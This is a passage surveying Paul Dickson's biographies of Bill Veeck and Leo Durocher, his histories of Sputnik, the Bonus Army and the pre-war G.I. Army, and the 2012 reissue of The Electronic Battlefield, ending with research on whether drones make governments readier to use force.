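Dickson said in 2007 that he loved language but that "my real heart is in the narrative". Five years later he published *Bill Veeck: Baseball's Greatest Maverick*. The Dayton Daily News article *Meet one of baseball's most famous and infamous personalities* describes it as his first biography after more than 60 books. Veeck owned three major-league teams between 1946 and 1980, one of them twice. He integrated the American League by signing Larry Doby in 1947, and once sent up a batter who was three feet seven inches tall.

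Dickson drew on newspapers and more than a hundred interviews, and used them to test one of Veeck's most disputed stories. Veeck said that after the 1942 season he had planned to buy the Philadelphia Phillies and fill the team with Negro Leagues players, but that the baseball commissioner had arranged a sale to someone else. Some historians suspected he had made this up to promote his 1962 memoir. According to Briley's *Review of Paul Dickson's "Bill Veeck"*, Dickson found several references to the plan in African American newspapers of the 1940s.

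Those references are good evidence that Veeck did not invent the story for the memoir. They don't prove that the commissioner stopped him, since the papers may have got the story from Veeck, and nobody has found archival records of the plan or the commissioner's part in it.

The book won the 2012 Casey Award, a prize for baseball books. Briley found its portrait "essentially heroic", although Dickson acknowledges that Veeck virtually abandoned his first wife and their two children. The Washington Times (2012) called it balanced but short of new material. The reviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *In the Strike Zone*, who had known Veeck, called it authoritative. He or she also found "a bit of a term-paper feel" in places because Dickson had to rely on old anecdotes.

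Dickson had the opposite problem with Leo Durocher, the 1951 Giants manager and subject of *Leo Durocher: Baseball's Prodigal Son* (2017). Durocher had far fewer admirers, and Dickson told Bruce Markusen in *Talking Ball* that his autobiography was "fascinating but totally unreliable". Durocher boasted, for instance, of skating from Springfield, Massachusetts, to Boston and back in a day. Dickson pointed out that the Connecticut River runs north to south, so Durocher could not have skated along it to Boston.

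History News Network's *Review of Paul Dickson's "Leo Durocher"* notes that Durocher left no papers, so readers rarely encounter his voice directly. Dickson therefore worked mainly from newspapers and the papers of people who had dealt with Durocher, including the Dodgers executive Branch Rickey, the player Jackie Robinson and the journalist Arthur Mann. The review also says that Dickson acknowledged the Giants' use of electronic surveillance in 1951. Yet in 2020 he told Farther Off the Wall that electronics had become a factor from 1965, 14 years later than the biography's date. That year, he said, Durocher, by then a television commentator, used a network camera to read signs with Vice President Hubert Humphrey.

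Kirkus Reviews (2016) praised the research and prose in Dickson's book on Leo Durocher, but doubted that people with no interest in baseball would want to read a whole book about such an unpleasant man. Of the three reviewers excerpted in Book Marks' *Leo Durocher*, one admired how thoroughly Dickson debunked the legend and another wanted more insight into the man. The third found the book occasionally "as dry as old newspaper clippings", but thought Durocher's life was colourful enough to make up for it.

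## American history books and the reissue of The Electronic Battlefield, 2001–2026

In his history books, Dickson returns to subjects from his early reporting: the armed forces, new technology and how officials in Washington behave under pressure. The main ones are *Sputnik: The Shock of the Century* (2001), *The Bonus Army* (2005), written with Thomas B. Allen, and *The Rise of the G.I. Army, 1940–1941* (2020). A small press reissued *The Electronic Battlefield* in 2012.

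### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It did little except send out a radio signal, but the rocket that carried it was a version of one meant to deliver nuclear warheads to other continents. Besides hurting Americans' pride, the launch therefore gave them a practical reason to worry.

According to The Globalist, Walker published Dickson's history of Sputnik in 2001 and reissued it in hardback in 2007, when a paperback also appeared. The new editions were probably timed for the fiftieth anniversary of the satellite's launch. The book became the basis for a film, *Sputnik Mania*.

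Grove Atlantic's page for Dickson's later book *The Rise of the G.I. Army, 1940-1941* also quotes newspaper reviews of *Sputnik*. *USA Today* called it a serious book in a breezy style, covering the science, Cold War attitudes and "a media-driven crisis" about the satellite, which newspapers had nicknamed the Red Moon. That suggests Dickson treated the public alarm as something to explain separately from the military threat. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* saw a portrait of a country both frightened and amazed. Publishers pick such quotations to sell books, so they can only show what reviewers liked.

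In response to the alarm, the Eisenhower administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958 so that a rival's technology would not surprise the United States again. Twelve years later the agency was helping to pay for the electronic battlefield, the subject of Dickson's 1976 book. The Globalist groups *Sputnik* with *Think Tanks* as studies of the forces behind the information age, but *Sputnik* has at least as much in common with the 1976 book, because both describe how fear of an enemy made expensive military research possible.

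### The Bonus Army

Congress had promised veterans of the First World War a bonus, but they could not collect it until 1945. In the summer of 1932, with the Depression near its worst, thousands of them went to Washington to demand the money early. On 28 July the Army, under General Douglas MacArthur, drove them out of the capital with infantry, cavalry and six light tanks.

Allen, Dickson's co-author, was an editor at *National Geographic* who wrote many books on military history and espionage. The author note for the 2012 edition of *The Electronic Battlefield* dates *The Bonus Army* to 1 February 2005, though some lists of Dickson's work give December 2004.

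The note also gives a figure of about 45,000 veterans for the march, which is probably too high. A common estimate is about 43,000 people in all, of whom only 17,000 were veterans and the rest were relatives and supporters. The veterans camped in the capital.

According to the note, the march changed the course of American history by leading to the GI Bill, the 1944 law that helped returning soldiers pay for college and buy homes. The connection is plausible because politicians who remembered 1932 knew what could happen when the government sent soldiers home with a promise but no money, and by 1944 they expected millions more to return. But the law came twelve years after the march, during a different war, and its supporters also feared mass unemployment once the fighting stopped. The march was more likely one of several causes than the decisive one.

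Reviewers admired the research. In the *New York Times*, Janet Maslin called the book "revealing and bleakly fascinating", and the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* said it debunked many myths about the episode. Taylor Branch, a historian of the civil rights movement, compared its portraits of the marchers to *Let Us Now Praise Famous Men*, the classic account of poor Alabama farmers in the Depression. These quotations also come from Grove Atlantic's page. PBS stations showed a documentary based on the book in May 2006, and the authors sold an option for a feature film.

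*The Bonus Army* has less to do with technology than Dickson's other military histories, but it bears on a question William Proxmire asked in the 1970 Senate debate about whether the government might use the electronic battlefield at home. In 1932 the government had used the Army, including tanks, against veterans near the Capitol.

### The Rise of the G.I. Army

George Patton, one of the officers who helped clear the veterans out of Washington, is also prominent in Dickson's 2020 book, this time as a tank commander. In the National WWII Museum's April 2020 essay *Author Paul Dickson on the Creation of the G.I. Army*, Dickson explained that he wrote the book because he had long wondered how the United States prepared for the war that began when Germany invaded Poland, a month after he was born. The U.S. Army was smaller than Portugal's in September 1939, but it had more than a million men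 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor 828 days after the invasion.

Dickson gives much of the credit to George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff. Marshall removed senior officers he thought unfit and created the Officer Candidate School, which let talented enlisted men rise to command. He also took advantage of the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression programme that put poor young men to work on public land. The Army ran its camps, so many officers had already learned to house, feed and organise large numbers of civilians.

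The men came from the country's first peacetime draft, in 1940. They were required to serve only twelve months, and by August 1941 the Army was about to lose nearly a million of them. In *The Rise of the G.I Army 1940-1941*, a review for the Australian Army, Lieutenant Colonel McLeod Wood writes that the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to keep them in uniform. If one member had switched sides, the bill would have failed, four months before Pearl Harbor.

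The new army then practised in huge mock battles, held in 1941 in Tennessee, Louisiana and the Carolinas. The largest involved about 400,000 men. Some soldiers carried wooden rifles, and photographs of them helped persuade politicians and manufacturers that the Army needed modern equipment. Marshall also learned from the exercises which commanders were capable. Patton's tanks finished one two-day task in seven hours, according to a headline of the time. Dwight Eisenhower, who also made his name in the manoeuvres, later wrote that the truck and troop movements in Louisiana had foreshadowed the rapid advance through France in 1944.

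Accounts of *The Rise of the G.I. Army, 1940–1941* give several figures for the Army's size. The later ones come from the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, and Publishers Weekly.

| Date | Men in the US Army | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of the First World War | more than 2 million | National WWII Museum |
| 1935 | 118,750 | National WWII Museum |
| September 1939 | 190,000 | Wood |
| October 1941 | more than 1.5 million | Daily Times |
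| December 1942 | 4.5 million | Publishers Weekly |

MacArthur's remark that the Army could fit into Yankee Stadium was about the Army of 1935, but Kirkus Reviews mistakenly applies it to the Army of 1939, which it puts at fewer than 120,000 soldiers. The Army grew about eightfold in the 25 months from September 1939 to October 1941, so Grove Atlantic slightly overstates the recovery when it says the Army grew tenfold in not much more than eighteen months.

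Dickson built much of the narrative from newspapers of the period, a method that Bob Duffy (2020) praised in the *Washington Independent Review of Books*. He also used draftees' recollections. One draftee mailed Marshall a steak he considered too tough to eat, and Marshall wrote to the man's commanding officer telling him to improve the food. The *Wall Street Journal* reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks, highlighted the book's account of Black soldiers and civil-rights leaders struggling against segregation in the Army.

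Reviewers were generally enthusiastic. *Publishers Weekly* even thought Dickson had made a convincing case that the United States would have lost the war without the transformation. In his essay for the museum, he claimed only that without Marshall and the draft the war would have lasted longer and killed more people. That smaller claim is much easier to defend, since the outcome also depended on what Britain, the Soviet Union and China did.

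Wood's one serious criticism is that Dickson mentions the fighting abroad without explaining that it gave the Americans the time they needed, and that they learned from watching it. This is a fair objection to a book whose subtitle says America "forged" its army before Pearl Harbor. Marshall could spend two years training recruits and holding rehearsals because other countries were holding off Germany and Japan.

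The army of the 1930s was also much warier of machines than the one Dickson had written about in the 1970s. It kept horse cavalry as its elite mobile force. Eisenhower recalled that when he argued for more tanks as a young officer, his superiors called his ideas dangerous and threatened him with a court-martial if he published them. By 1969 General Westmoreland was publicly promising a battlefield that ran on computers and sensors. The Electronic Battlefield describes an army that spent heavily on a system before anyone had shown how well it worked, whereas Dickson's later book describes one that was slow to adopt a weapon that worked.

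*The Rise of the G.I. Army* is apparently still Dickson's latest book. His author page on AbeBooks, a bookselling site, describes it as his most recent "narrative". He could have published a reference work since then, but lists of his books do not show one.

### The 2012 edition

FoxAcre Press published *The Electronic Battlefield* in paperback on 28 June 2012, 36 years after the first edition. Worlds Without End describes FoxAcre as a small press that offers reprints of classic science fiction, guides to writing and publishing, and general nonfiction.

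A personal connection probably helps explain how the book came to FoxAcre Press. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Allen, Roger MacBride 1957-* identifies the science fiction writer Roger MacBride Allen as the publisher of FoxAcre and the son of Thomas B. Allen, Dickson's co-author on *The Bonus Army*. The entry dates from about 2004, so it doesn't prove that he still ran the press in 2012. But he had close ties to it, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Allen, Roger MacBride* lists a FoxAcre reprint of one of his own novels in 2000, when the press was in Takoma Park, Maryland, another suburb of Washington. Father and son shared an interest in military technology, and in 2008 they published a book together about the technology of the Civil War.

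The younger Allen had written a guide to printing books on demand, which FoxAcre published. Printing copies as customers order them lets a publisher avoid paying for a large print run in advance, so an old book with a modest readership can be worth reissuing. FoxAcre may have produced *The Electronic Battlefield* this way, though the listings do not identify it as print-on-demand.

The new edition is most likely a straight reprint. The publisher called the book a "classic account", and the listings mention no new introduction or revisions, which publishers usually advertise. They don't mention an e-book either. The new edition has 260 pages, 16 more than the 1976 edition. The extra pages could hold a new introduction, but a different page size or typeface could easily account for them too.

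The publisher describes the book differently than its first reviewer did. The description begins with drones that spy on and attack targets "on commands from half a world away". It then covers the morality of fighting without risk, whether an operator can tell a band of terrorists from a wedding party, satellite images, and attacks on computers. It mentions Vietnam only at the end, where the publisher promises the story of how all this began.

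In 1976 Kirkus Reviews treated pilotless aircraft as one item among many in the book. The 2012 description also does not mention the Pentagon's budget, although hidden spending had been one of the main complaints against the programme. Its question about the wedding party resembles one Proxmire raised in 1970, when he asked how sensors could tell soldiers from women and children.

Blackwell's, a British bookseller, prints the same text under the heading "Publisher's Synopsis". The comparison with drones is therefore FoxAcre's and is not evidence of Dickson's own view of his book. Dickson does not appear to have said anything publicly about drones or artificial intelligence since 2012.

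The description is only partly right as history. It sets the birth of the electronic battlefield in the "waning days" of the Vietnam conflict, but the Jason scientists proposed the barrier in 1966, and the system in Laos, Igloo White, began operating in 1967, while the American war was still growing. Igloo White did resemble drone warfare in one respect, since analysts at a base in Thailand used distant sensors to choose targets they could not see. It also spared the United States from sending large numbers of ground troops into Laos, but American aircrews still had to fly there to attack the targets, and the enemy could shoot them down. Drones take aircrews out of danger as well, which makes the old worry about remote warfare more pressing.

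### Do remote weapons make force easier to use?

Kirkus Reviews warned in 1976 that remote control would make it easier to fight without asking Congress. There was little evidence either way at the time. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, has since studied the question in *The Remote Revolution: Drones and Modern Statecraft* (2025).

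His methods included experiments in which national security professionals played war games (Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). He also surveyed experts and the public, wrote detailed case studies and searched archives for the longer history of drones. These methods make up for one another's weaknesses. A war game can put players in the same crisis twice and change only whether the aircraft has a pilot, which is impossible with historical cases. But players know that nobody will die, so real cases are also useful.

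Lin-Greenberg found that drones make leaders willing to use force in a wider range of situations, especially in crises short of war. Losing a drone is less expensive and less politically damaging than losing a crew, so a government that loses one is also less likely to retaliate. He writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that they give leaders options more forceful than a protest but less dangerous than sending a pilot.

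Recent events in Europe fit this pattern. NATO countries have typically tried to shoot down drones that Russia has sent into their territory, but NATO aircraft only intercepted the three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025. Despite the greater use of force, the drone incidents did not generally set off a larger military response.

His historical example is more speculative. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because both governments could have kept quiet. Nobody can test this, and Khrushchev might have wanted to publicise the intrusion anyway.

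These findings largely support the 1976 warning about how readily governments would use force. Lin-Greenberg's more reassuring result addresses a different fear, that frequent drone use would lead to bigger wars. If anything, his result could add to the concern about Congress, because a president who expects an operation to stay small and kill no Americans has less reason to ask for a vote, and legislators have less reason to demand one. Lin-Greenberg also warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders who think drones carry little risk may get into more confrontations.

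The evidence about escalation is also narrower than the evidence about willingness to use force. Much of it concerns disputes between governments in which one side loses an unmanned aircraft. Much less of it covers what happens when a drone kills people on the ground, who were the main concern of Proxmire's question and of FoxAcre's reference to a wedding party. Lin-Greenberg calls his predictions probabilistic and accepts that a leader could one day use drones against a target so important that a major response would be inevitable.
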